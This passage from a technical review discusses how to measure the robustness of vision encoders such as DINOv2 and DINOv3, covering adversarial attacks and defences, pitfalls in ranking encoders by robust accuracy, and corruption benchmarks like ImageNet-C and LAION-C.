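- More steps, more averaging and a different loss left 11.3%.

Combining this with a second team's attack lowered accuracy to 10.9%. The figures come from 100 test images, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

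A quick check would have given a warning sign that the attack was weak. The tester retrains the classifier's last layer so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial version nearby, then runs the original attack. The attack should succeed every time, but here it succeeded on only 60% of images. Because the check tests the attack itself, it works even when nobody knows how robust the defence is.

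Attack code can also have bugs. The first version of the same study reported results from image changes up to ten times larger than the budget allowed, because each stage of the attack applied the limit relative to the previous stage's output instead of the original image. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program. Anyone running a benchmark could do the same with very little extra work.

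AutoAttack can fail even when every part of a network is differentiable. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) put a small trainable network in front of ordinary classifiers and combined several of these models at random. The ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which the paper attributes to masked gradients. AutoAttack's version for random classifiers has no gradient-free attack to use when gradients are masked.

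*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke all thirteen defences it examined, although nearly all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. The paper's conclusion that this work cannot be automated now looks too strong. In *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025), an agent built on a language model broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises and 9 of 51 taken from real research code. Agents have since become much better at working with unfamiliar code.

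### When every encoder scores zero

Most public encoders had no adversarial training, and at 8/255 their robust accuracy is at or near zero, as it is for DINO and DINOv2. The test shows that they are all fragile but can't be used to rank them, since scores of 0.01% and 0.03% on 10,000 images differ by only two images.

A smaller budget spreads the scores out. Testers could plot accuracy against budgets such as 0.25/255, 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. Changes below 1/255 are too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit image file, so those results reflect the encoder more than a practical attack. Very small budgets also tend to rank encoders in the same order as standard accuracy, which is the accuracy at a budget of zero. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image, which helps reveal masked gradients.

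Another option is to find the smallest change that makes the classifier fail on each image and report the mean or median size. This uses the same information as the curve of accuracy against budget, because accuracy at a given budget is the share of images that need a larger change. Attacks such as FAB give an upper bound on each size, because they may miss a smaller change.

The choice of summary can still reverse a ranking. This invented example has five images. Distances are in units of 1/255, and a distance of 0 means the classifier was wrong before the attack.

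| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful changes | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 3.0 | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Accuracy at 0.5/255 | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy at 1/255 | 20% | 0% |
| Accuracy at 8/255 | 0% | 0% |
| Mean distance | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Median distance | 0.6 | 0.7 |

A has the higher mean distance because of one very robust image, but B has the higher median and is more accurate at a budget of 0.5/255. Averaging accuracy evenly over all budgets would also favour A, because the area under the accuracy curve equals the mean distance. It is best to publish the whole curve and to choose the budget for any ranking before seeing the results.

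The budget also affects how large a difference looks. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) compared face classifiers designed to stop attackers from reconstructing the training photographs. For each one-point fall in successful reconstructions, robust accuracy was 0.31 to 5.4 points lower, depending on how large an adversarial change was allowed.

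### What a single budget leaves out

A high score at 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm shows robustness only under that norm. Athalye and colleagues point out that training only on ℓ∞ attacks gives limited protection under other distance measures. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that norm limits poorly describe real attackers, who may rotate an image or cover part of it, but they defend the test because a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

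*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the 8/255 budget is too strong. Even simple detectors recognised nearly all the images that AutoAttack had altered within this budget, so the paper concludes that such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. But those attacks were not designed to avoid detection. Tramèr and colleagues got past many detectors by making the attacked image's internal features match those of an ordinary image from another class. The objection does more to show that a realistic system has parts besides the classifier than to justify trusting a fragile encoder.

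Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, set no perturbation budget. They tested 36 models, including DINOv2, on visible alterations such as geometric masks laid over the image. This avoids the floor problem. The alterations fooled the largest DINOv2 least often, on 10.3% of the images on average. However, every model was given the same alterations, with no search for the worst one, so the test cannot replace an attack. Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 classifiers on masked images, which helped with new mask shapes but not with new colours.

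In a separate check, six people labelled masked photographs from ten classes and were right more than 93% of the time even with the heaviest masks, so the masks left the objects recognisable. That isn't always true of attacks at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best classifier got wrong under AutoAttack and showed them to three people and GPT-4. They judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning the image no longer clearly showed its labelled class. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the classifier.

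Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy on the attacked test set at about 90%, assuming that people would get all the other images right. A score of 100% may therefore be impossible, and undesirable. The estimate is rough because all three people were on the research team. They also mislabelled some of the unaltered versions, so the attack caused only some of the 10% error.

This ceiling matters mainly for very robust classifiers, because an ordinary encoder fails long before the image looks like something else to a person. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that adversarial images mislead people more often when the attack targeted a robust network.

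Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the test, which raises their classifier's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Their list of images to remove contains only images that their own classifier got wrong, so using it in a ranking would give that classifier an advantage over every other classifier. A ranking would need a list drawn from attacks on several classifiers.

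## Attacking the embedding and testing other tasks

An attacker can download DINOv2 but usually can't see the head that a developer trained on it or find out what the system does. An embedding attack requires neither the head nor knowledge of the task, and the same altered images may work against every system that shares the encoder. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who has the public weights but knows neither the pre-training images nor the downstream task.

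### Moving the embedding

For an encoder f and an image x, the embedding attack looks for the change δ that solves

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

PGD can do the search, using this distance in place of the classification loss. It has to start from a slightly altered copy of the image, because at the original image the distance is zero, its minimum, and there is no useful gradient to follow. Some attacks instead use cosine similarity, which depends on the embedding's direction but not its length. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) attack DINOv2 this way in *Robustness Tokens*.

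A vision transformer returns one embedding for each patch and one for the whole image, called the class token. The tester has to choose which to attack. Attacking the class token makes sense if the head classifies whole images, but segmentation and depth estimation rely mainly on the patch embeddings.

Moving an embedding a long way doesn't always cause a mistake. Suppose an encoder returns (2, 0) for a photograph of a cat, and the head answers "cat" whenever the first number is positive. Within the budget, the attacker can move the embedding to (−1, 0), a distance of 3, or to (2, 5), a distance of 5. The embedding attack produces (2, 5) because it is farther away, and the head still answers "cat". An attack through the head would produce (−1, 0), which changes the answer.

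### One pattern for every image

Unlike the attack above, which computes a new change for each image, a universal attack computes a single change that works on as many images as possible. It is weaker, but the attacker computes the change only once and can then add it to any image.

Zhou and colleagues' AdvEncoder trains a small network to produce the pattern. The objective pushes the embeddings of altered images away from those of the originals while keeping the change small. It also rewards changes to fine detail, because image networks rely heavily on texture. Zhou and colleagues added this term after noticing that a large change may still leave an image within its own class. The same method can produce a patch, which is visible but covers only a small area, so it is easier to use on physical objects.

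They tested ResNet-18 encoders from 14 pre-training methods, one of which, SupCon, uses labels. A pattern computed from CIFAR-10 images changed between 57.07% (SimCLR) and 93.62% (SupCon) of CIFAR-10 predictions. On STL-10, SimCLR was again the least vulnerable, at 30.11%, and SupCon the most, at 71.88%. The three most vulnerable encoders and the two least vulnerable were the same on both datasets, but DeepCluster v2 went from third least vulnerable to fourth most vulnerable.

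Universal attacks can therefore separate encoders that would all score zero under a per-image attack. But the ranking reflects how well one pattern generator worked against each encoder, so SimCLR's lower figure doesn't show that it would resist a stronger attack.

### DINO and DINOv2 on three tasks

Kowalczuk and colleagues compared embedding attacks with attacks on the complete system for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. They wanted encoders that suit all three tasks, so they rejected SimCLR and SimSiam, whose embeddings gave poor segmentation and depth estimates in preliminary tests. That left DINO with a ViT-B/16, DINOv2 with a ViT-S/14 and a ViT-B/14, and the DeACL-trained copy of DINO. They kept each encoder frozen and added a linear head for each task. All attacks had a perturbation budget of 8/255 and used 20 steps of 2/255 from a random start.

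For segmentation they used SegPGD, a 2022 attack by Gu and colleagues. An ordinary attack on segmentation can waste effort by raising the loss on pixels that are already wrong. SegPGD weights the two groups of pixels differently:

loss = (1 − λ)/(HW) · Σ (loss on correct pixels) + λ/(HW) · Σ (loss on wrong pixels)

H and W are the image's height and width. The weight λ starts at zero, so the first step targets only correctly classified pixels. It then rises steadily until both groups count about equally, which helps keep misclassified pixels from becoming correct again. SegPGD needs far fewer steps than plain PGD for a similar effect. For depth estimation, the attack raises the average error over all pixels.

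The table compares ordinary DINO with the DeACL version. Segmentation scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the correct answer assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average over all classes. Depth scores are root mean square errors in metres, so lower is better.

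| Dataset | DINO, no attack | DINO, embedding attack | DINO, task attack | DeACL, no attack | DeACL, embedding attack | DeACL, task attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 94% | 1% | 0% | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 76% | 0% | 0% | 72% | 55% | 3% |
| STL-10 (accuracy) | 98% | 0% | 0% | 97% | 83% | 23% |
| ADE20k (mIoU) | 27% | 1% | 1% | 24% | 14% | 1% |
| Cityscapes (mIoU) | 45% | 6% | 6% | 36% | 31% | 3% |
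| PASCAL VOC (mIoU) | 56% | 6% | 0% | 51% | 30% | 2% |
| NYU-Depth v2 (error) | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

DeACL protected well against the embedding attack on every dataset, but hardly at all against the task attack except on STL-10. In depth estimation, it removed about two thirds of the extra error caused by the embedding attack but only about an eighth of that caused by the task attack. Over 100 epochs of training, resistance to the embedding attack improved mostly in the first 10 and then levelled off, while accuracy under PGD stayed flat on every dataset except STL-10.

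Making DINO robust with DeACL lowers its scores on unaltered images by an amount that depends on the task. It loses 3 of its 94 points on CIFAR-10, but 9 of its 45 points, a fifth of its score, on the street scenes in Cityscapes. Testing only on CIFAR-10 would make the loss seem very small.

Depth estimation also distinguishes encoders that tie under the classification attack, where DINO and both versions of DINOv2 score 0% on all three datasets. The larger DINOv2 has the lowest depth error of the three encoders on unaltered images (0.46) but the highest under the depth attack (2.74). DINO has the highest error on unaltered images and the lowest under attack.

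The embedding attack was sometimes stronger than the task attack. On PASCAL VOC, the embedding attack left both versions of DINOv2 at 0%, while SegPGD left them at 1%. The difference is tiny, but it shows that SegPGD with 20 steps doesn't always find the worst change either. Running both attacks and reporting the lower score takes little effort.

### Why DeACL did better in its original tests

In the original DeACL paper, Zhang and colleagues reported 53.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, with a linear head and the same 8/255 budget. Kowalczuk and colleagues got 2%. They attribute the difference to the data, since Zhang's team trained and tested on CIFAR-10, whereas the robust DINO was trained on ImageNet, which is also the source of STL-10.

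The data probably explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Going from CIFAR-10 to STL-10 raises accuracy under attack by 21 points, while the gap to Zhang's result is 52 points. The AIR paper reports an effect of similar size for another method, DynACL, whose encoder lost about 20 points on CIFAR-10 when it was pre-trained on CIFAR-100 images instead. Even on its best dataset, the robust DINO is 31 points below the original DeACL result, although scores on different datasets are only roughly comparable.

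A difference in the attack budget could explain much of the rest. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained the robust DINO with a budget of 4/255 and tested it at 8/255, according to their appendix. Zhang and colleagues used 8/255 for both training and testing.

The two papers also describe the training attacks differently. Zhang and colleagues attack the encoder they are training. Kowalczuk and colleagues write that they generate the adversarial images with the original pre-trained encoder. If so, the new encoder never trained against attacks aimed at itself, which would be a serious weakness. But the description may just be imprecise, because an encoder trained this way would be unlikely to keep 73% accuracy under an embedding attack aimed directly at it.

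Weight decay is a less likely cause, because Kowalczuk and colleagues used none and Zhang and colleagues got 40.45% under PGD with almost none. The architectures also differ, a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-18 respectively, and neither paper isolates the effect of architecture.

The easiest check is to attack the existing robust DINO at 4/255, which requires no new training. If its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises a lot, the budget was a large part of the problem. Retraining on ImageNet with 8/255 would then show how much of the gap is due to the data. Until someone runs these tests, the 2% is a sound result for one encoder at one budget, but weak evidence that DeACL fails whenever the downstream images are unfamiliar.

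### What an embedding attack can establish

Like any other attack, an embedding attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If it reduces accuracy to almost nothing, the system is fragile and the tester can stop. If accuracy stays high, the tester still has to attack the complete system.

Certifying robustness would require proving that no change within the budget can move the embedding by more than some distance r. A linear head would then be safe on every image it labels correctly whose embedding is further than r from the nearest decision boundary. The attack can't prove this, because the largest movement it finds may be much smaller than the largest possible one.

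The bound is looser for some tasks than for others. Image retrieval finds the stored pictures whose embeddings are closest to the query's, so moving the query's embedding is nearly the same as attacking the task. In *Dithering Defense*, an attack on DINOv2's embedding with a budget of only 3/255 cut mean average precision from 84.46% to 0.46%. This score measures how highly the system ranks the right pictures.

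The damage was smaller with PaliGemma, which passes the embeddings to a language model. PGD on the image encoder's output lowered accuracy on yes/no questions about pictures from 95.94% to 82.44%. A stronger attack called SIA, which averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image, lowered it to 70.97%. Neither attack computed gradients through the language model, so an attack on the task itself might lower accuracy further.

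A benchmark for general-purpose encoders should run a task attack for each task its conclusions cover and list the results separately, because good classification scores under attack are not evidence of robustness in segmentation or depth estimation.

### Defences around public encoders

Retraining a large public encoder on attacked images takes a lot of compute and can disrupt systems that depend on its existing embeddings. Several recent defences instead add a component before, inside or alongside the encoder. Their scores depend heavily on whether the attacker in the test knows about the added component.

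The table gives classification accuracy. The rows come from different datasets, budgets and attacks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Defence | No attack | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker models the defence | What the best-informed attack left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-noise diffusion | 95.5% | 46.3% | 0.0% | Averaging over the noise |
| High-noise diffusion | 80.6% | 79.4% | 64.5% | Averaging over the noise |
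| Dithering and blur | 90.8% | 79.6% | 77.3% | Apparently the blur |
| Robustness Tokens | 83.1% | 50.0% | Not tested | The tokens |
| ZePAD | 92.9% | 80.1% | Not tested | The fine-tuned weights, the private encoder and the voting rule |

**Diffusion.** The first two rows show how much a defence's success can depend on what the attacker knows. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to each image, then removes it with a pre-trained diffusion model, a kind of image generator, before DINOv2 processes the result. With a little noise, the defence does not lower accuracy on ordinary images and seems to block almost half of the PGD attacks. Accuracy falls to zero once the attacker runs the same denoising step during the attack.

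Heavy noise is a better defence, but it worsens performance on unaltered images. The small DINOv2 loses 14 points in classification, 18 in segmentation and 22 in retrieval, and its depth error rises by 44%. The informed attack drew only one sample of noise at each step. Averaging the gradient over many samples, as attackers do with other randomised defences, might lower the 64.5% further.

*Dithering Defense* rounds every colour value to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels, a technique from printing. Its best-performing versions then blur the image. The paper tests an informed attacker, who rounds the image during the attack but skips the rounding when computing the gradient. With three levels and blur, accuracy is only 2.2 points lower under this attack than under an uninformed one.

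However, the attack as described doesn't include the blur, and the results suggest that the attack as run didn't either. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so an attacker can compute the gradient through it exactly, and blur alone should then offer little protection. Yet accuracy was still 67.37% under the "informed" attack when blur was the only defence.

Results for high-noise diffusion support the same conclusion. Both papers tested it with the same encoder, photographs, budget and number of steps. The attacker who modelled the diffusion step reduced accuracy to 64.5% with PGD, while the attacker in *Dithering Defense*, who modelled rounding, reduced it only to 78.11%. That attacker wasn't properly informed about the other defences in the comparison, so the paper can't show that dithering beats them. Half of the informed settings also rounded the image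 at every step, and one such attack left even the undefended DINOv2 at 91.61%, so it was too weak to test a defence.

**Robustness Tokens.** A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of vectors, one per patch. Pulfer and colleagues append ten secret vectors, called tokens, and train them to keep DINOv2's embeddings close to the original ones, both for ordinary images and for images attacked without the tokens. Training takes only 1,600 ImageNet images and about 200 updates.

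Pulfer and colleagues compute every attack on DINOv2 without the tokens, including the AutoAttack runs behind the 46.4% for the ViT-B. These are therefore transfer attacks, though the researchers call them white-box because the attacker knows DINOv2's weights and training data. Training doesn't prepare the tokens for an attack computed through them, so accuracy under such an attack could be far lower.

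The attacks were also milder than their 8/255 budget allows. Pulfer and colleagues kept the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how closely two images match, at 40 decibels or more, which limits the root mean square change to about 2.6/255.

Their results give another reason to test tasks separately. Under attack, the two largest DINOv2 encoders with tokens classify about 63% of images correctly, and the smallest only 31.9%. In segmentation, the smallest scores highest, with 24.6% compared with 21.2% and 23.3% for the two largest. It also has the most stable embeddings under an embedding attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the originals, compared with 0.89 for the two largest, so a ranking by embedding stability would put the worst classifier first.

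**ZePAD**, the defence proposed in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, combines two public encoders fine-tuned on attacked images with a third that the defender trains privately on ordinary images. Each encoder has its own head, and the more confident heads get more weight in the final answer. The main tests use AdvEncoder's universal patterns with a budget of 10/255.

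In the setting the paper calls white-box, the attacker knows both public encoders and their pre-training data. The paper describes no attack on the complete defended system. The extra knowledge didn't seem to help the attacker, since average accuracy under attack was higher than in the less informed setting on four of the six datasets. The two settings use different combinations of encoders, so the averages aren't strictly comparable, but a better-informed attacker should normally do more damage. ZePAD has no random or non-differentiable step that would prevent a standard attack, so a tester could run AutoAttack on the whole system.

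The claim of "zero sacrifice" on ordinary images also needs caution. With encoders pre-trained on ImageNet, ZePAD raised average accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 65.15% to 94.35%. Much of the gain may come from extra training rather than from the defence, because the private encoder had learned from those photographs, unlike the undefended public encoders.

### What a secret defence can claim

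Keeping part of a system secret is a legitimate defence, and it is useful if it stops the many attackers who will only download the public encoder and attack that. Pulfer and colleagues can fairly claim that a ViT-B with their tokens keeps 50% accuracy against adversarial images made using the public DINOv2. This result measures robustness to transferred attacks, so "white-box robust accuracy" is the wrong name for it.

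For the secret to count for more, it has to be easy to replace and hard to work out, as Carlini and colleagues require. Tokens meet the first condition because training them takes little compute. They may fail the second for the same reason, as Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge, since attackers can train their own. A tester could check by training several sets independently, attacking through one set and testing the resulting images on a system that uses another. If accuracy stays near 50%, keeping the tokens secret does protect the system. Running Square Attack on the defended system would be a useful second test. An attack with the actual tokens would show what happens if they leak.

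Rankings also need a separate table for secret defences. The 50% for Robustness Tokens is not directly comparable with the 2% for the DeACL version of DINO, because Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked the DeACL encoder directly, with full access to its weights. A like-for-like test would subject both defences to the same attacks, with results for images prepared on the original undefended encoder in one column and for attacks through the complete defended system in another.

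## Testing under image corruptions

In a corruption test, the tester runs every system on the same corrupted images and counts the correct labels. This takes much less computation than AutoAttack, and because the test doesn't search for adversarial examples, a high score can't be due to a search that missed them. But the encoders' ranking depends on which corruptions the test includes, how severe they are and how the tester averages the results.

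### Building ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. The types fall into four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which occurs because light arrives in discrete particles; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
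- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion (stretching or squeezing small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption type comes in five severities, from barely noticeable to drastic, for a total of 3.75 million test images. CIFAR-10-C applies the same types and severities to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

Both sets are for testing only. Earlier research had found that training on one kind of blur does not make a network robust to other kinds, so a good score after training on the test corruptions is weak evidence of robustness to other corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and ask researchers to disclose any training on the test corruptions. They supply four extra corruption types for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation.

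### Mean corruption error and mean accuracy

The usual summary for ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error (mCE), which compares a system's errors with those of AlexNet. For each corruption type c, the tester adds up the error rates E at the five severities s and divides by AlexNet's total:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mCE is the average of the 15 CE values, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) explains that dividing by AlexNet's error gives the corruptions roughly equal influence on the result. Without this division, the corruptions that cause the most errors would tend to dominate.

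RobustSSL instead reports mean accuracy, without a reference model. The following invented example uses only two corruptions to show how the summaries can conflict. Each error is an average over the five severities, which gives the same ratios as summing the errors would.

| | Error under noise | Error under brightness | Mean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90% | 50% | 30% | 100.0 |
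| Encoder A | 60% | 40% | 50% | 73.3 |
| Encoder B | 72% | 30% | 49% | 70.0 |

For encoder A, the two ratios are 60/90 = 0.667 and 40/50 = 0.8, which average 0.733. For encoder B, they are 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.7. A has the higher mean accuracy, but B has the better mCE because AlexNet made fewer errors under brightness than under noise, so each point of error under brightness counts 1.8 times as much.

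Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any reference model will do, even one that is always wrong, which would turn the mCE into the plain mean error. The formula does still work, but the example shows that the choice of reference can decide the ranking. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the mean error and the mCE, which is good practice and takes almost no extra work because both use the same error rates.

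A model can also get a good mCE just by being accurate on unaltered images. Relative mCE corrects for this by subtracting each model's error on unaltered images from its error on corrupted ones before the division. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, much better than AlexNet's 100, but its relative mCE is 105.0, so it loses slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet does. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on unaltered images (25.6% compared with 23.9%) but does better on both corruption measures, with an mCE of 73.4 and a relative mCE of 92.8. Relative mCE is misleading on its own because a model that guesses at random loses no accuracy to corruption and scores zero, which is better than any of these models.

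### How fine-tuning changes the order

In the AIR paper, Xu and colleagues report mean accuracy over the 15 corruption types at severities 1, 3 and 5. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for ACL and DynACL with a frozen encoder and an ordinary linear head (SLF), and after training the whole network on attacked images (AFF).

| Severity | ACL, SLF | DynACL, SLF | ACL, AFF | DynACL, AFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
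| No corruption | 78.27% | 75.39% | 82.14% | 81.86% |
| 1 | 76.57% | 73.92% | 79.15% | 79.77% |
| 3 | 71.78% | 69.01% | 72.54% | 72.95% |
| 5 | 62.78% | 62.51% | 65.27% | 65.60% |

ACL leads at every severity under SLF, while DynACL leads at every severity under AFF. DynACL's leads are small, and at severity 5 its lead is not much larger than the variation between runs. The reversal is clearer when the encoders are pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10-C. At severity 1, ACL leads by 2.51 points under SLF and DynACL leads by 2.95 points under AFF.

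Xu and colleagues conjecture that DynACL does worse under SLF because it uses weak augmentation late in pre-training, which may make it overfit the CIFAR-10 training distribution. The accuracies don't fit this explanation well, because an encoder that had overfitted in this way should do well on uncorrupted test images and poorly on corrupted ones. DynACL is 2.88 points behind ACL on uncorrupted images, and its accuracy falls less than ACL's from there to severity 5 (12.88 points compared with 15.49). Part of the initial gap may come from the head, since the original DynACL paper reported a higher standard accuracy with the same encoder.

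With CIFAR-100 for both pre-training and testing, DynACL beats ACL under SLF at severity 1, by 44.19% to 43.14%, and ACL leads at severities 3 and 5, although the paper says that ACL always does much better under SLF. AIR does not always help. For encoders transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, adding AIR to DynACL lowers corruption accuracy at severity 5 from 47.40% to 45.08% when the linear head is trained on attacked images.

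An average over 15 corruption types can hide a severe weakness. At severity 5 under SLF, DynACL averages 68.2% on 13 of the types but scores 26.24% on fog and 17.66% on altered contrast. Random guessing would score 10%. AFF raises scores on the 13 types by 1.7 to 6.4 points, but on fog and contrast by less than 1.4. Fog and low contrast both shrink the brightness differences within an image, and adversarial training may cause an encoder to ignore small differences. Testing an ordinary contrastive encoder on the same images would help show whether adversarial training is responsible.

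Under SLF at severity 5, the results for individual corruption types average 62.05% for DynACL and 63.78% for DynACL with AIR, but the summary table gives 62.51% and 63.29%. AIR's lead is therefore 1.72 points based on the individual results, or 0.78 points based on the summary table. Under AFF, the averages match the summary table.

### DINOv3 and other public encoders

Siméoni and colleagues froze DINOv3 and eight other public encoders, trained a linear head for each on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and tested them on ImageNet-C. The ImageNet-C column of their results table reports mean corruption error (mCE), as its downward arrow indicates and the appendix confirms, although the caption calls the table's figures accuracies. DINOv3 has the lowest error and Franca the highest, so reading the column as accuracy would wrongly put Franca first and DINOv3 last.

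| Encoder | Learned from | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | Images with text | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | Several other encoders | 88.0% | 27.1 |
| AIMv2 | Images with text | 87.9% | 29.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with text | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO | Images | 85.9% | 31.2 |
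| EVA-CLIP | Images with text | 87.9% | 33.0 |
| Franca | Images | 84.8% | 40.0 |

DINOv3's mCE of 19.6 means that it made about a fifth as many errors as AlexNet, averaged over the corruption types, not that its accuracy was 80.4%.

Accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor predictor of how models rank by mCE. SigLIP 2 is 1.8 points more accurate than DINOv2 on ImageNet but has a much worse mCE. Size doesn't explain the ranking either, since DINOv3 and Web-DINO have different mCEs but both have 7 billion parameters. Comparing DINOv3 with DINOv2 can't isolate the effect of the training method, because DINOv3 is about six times as large and was trained on different data.

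For each head, Siméoni and colleagues tried 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay and chose the one that did best on the uncorrupted versions of the ImageNet-C photographs. Tuning on the same photographs used in the test could raise the scores, but probably only slightly, because there are 50,000 of them. Every encoder got the same search.

### Augmentations that resemble the test

Training with altered images can raise an ImageNet-C score because the alterations resemble the test corruptions. To examine this, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie built ImageNet-C-bar in 2021 from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. A training method that improves robustness in general should raise scores on both suites.

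The corruptions in ImageNet-C don't account for depth, so its fog doesn't thicken with distance. ImageNet-3DCC, from 2022, uses estimated scene depth to make distant objects foggier than near ones, or to blur only what lies outside the focal range.

The choice of suite can change which training method looks best. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two supervised classifiers that both reach 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet. One was trained with TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen alteration to each image, and the other with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

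| Suite | TrivialAugment, mCE | Mixup, mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 70.3 | 71.7 |
| ImageNet-C-bar | 75.5 | 71.4 |
| ImageNet-3DCC | 67.5 | 70.1 |

TrivialAugment wins on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC but loses clearly on ImageNet-C-bar. Some of the advantage remains on unfamiliar corruptions, since an ordinary ResNet-50 in the same table scores 79.4 on ImageNet-C-bar.

Yang and colleagues' own method, which favours the network's more stable features during training, shows a similar pattern. For a classifier trained with AugMix, another augmentation method, it improves the ImageNet-C score from 72.8 to 68.1 but slightly worsens the ImageNet-C-bar score from 74.8 to 75.4.

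Self-supervised encoders need the same check because many of them learn from altered copies of images. A comparison should list every augmentation used in pre-training and in training the head, and should include at least one corruption suite that doesn't resemble those augmentations.

### Encoders that have already seen the damage

Large web datasets already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a web dataset of about 400 million captioned images, for the corruption types in ImageNet-C and easily found similar pictures. An encoder trained on web images may therefore score well on ImageNet-C partly because it saw similar corruptions in training. The score can still be useful to someone whose photographs are blurred or compressed, but it is weaker evidence that the encoder can handle corruptions it hasn't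 seen.

LAION-C uses six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces small tiles with other pictures of a similar colour.
- **Glitched** shifts horizontal strips of the image and its colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as bent vertical segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with overlapping figures such as circles and stars.
- **Stickers** pastes on patches from other images.
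- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

LAION-C applies each distortion at five intensities. The photographs come from the ImageNet validation set, but the task has only 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people can take the test too. To score an ordinary ImageNet classifier, Li and colleagues average its probabilities over the ImageNet classes within each broad class and pick the broad class with the highest average. A tester who has already trained linear heads for ImageNet can therefore run LAION-C without training new ones.

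Li and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to models than ImageNet-C. They measured how far each suite's images were from LAION images using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the means and spreads of two sets of embeddings. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also did much worse on LAION-C. Neither result is conclusive, because severe corruption could increase both the distance and the errors even if similar images were common in the training data.

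A large vision transformer averaged 57.2% accuracy over the six distortions, and 87.7% after fine-tuning on other ImageNet photographs with the same distortions. Most of the images therefore still contained enough information to identify the object, and much of the original difficulty came from a lack of training on these distortions. On stickers, accuracy rose from 24.6% to only 67.4%, so the stickers may have hidden some of the objects.

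The tests covered 58 models and 19 people. The best models clearly beat the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the luminance checkerboard, and roughly matched the best person on the other three. Li and colleagues conclude that modern models have become better at handling unexpected images. This supports the view that progress on ImageNet-C was not only due to familiarity with its corruptions, though it doesn't show how much of DINOv3's lead is due to that familiarity.

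LAION-C could lose its value in the same way as ImageNet-C if developers train on it, so Li and colleagues ask people not to do so except as part of an analysis.

### Measuring how far the embedding moves

All these suites need a head and labels. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, instead measure how much ordinary edits change the embedding. They apply an edit such as JPEG compression to an image at five strengths, scale every embedding to length 1, and calculate three measures of spread:

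- The cosine measure is (1 − the lowest cosine similarity between any two embeddings) / 2.
- The Euclidean measure is half the largest distance between any two embeddings.
- DivergenceRadius is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings.

Higher values mean less robustness. Liu and colleagues argue that a good measure should have five properties:

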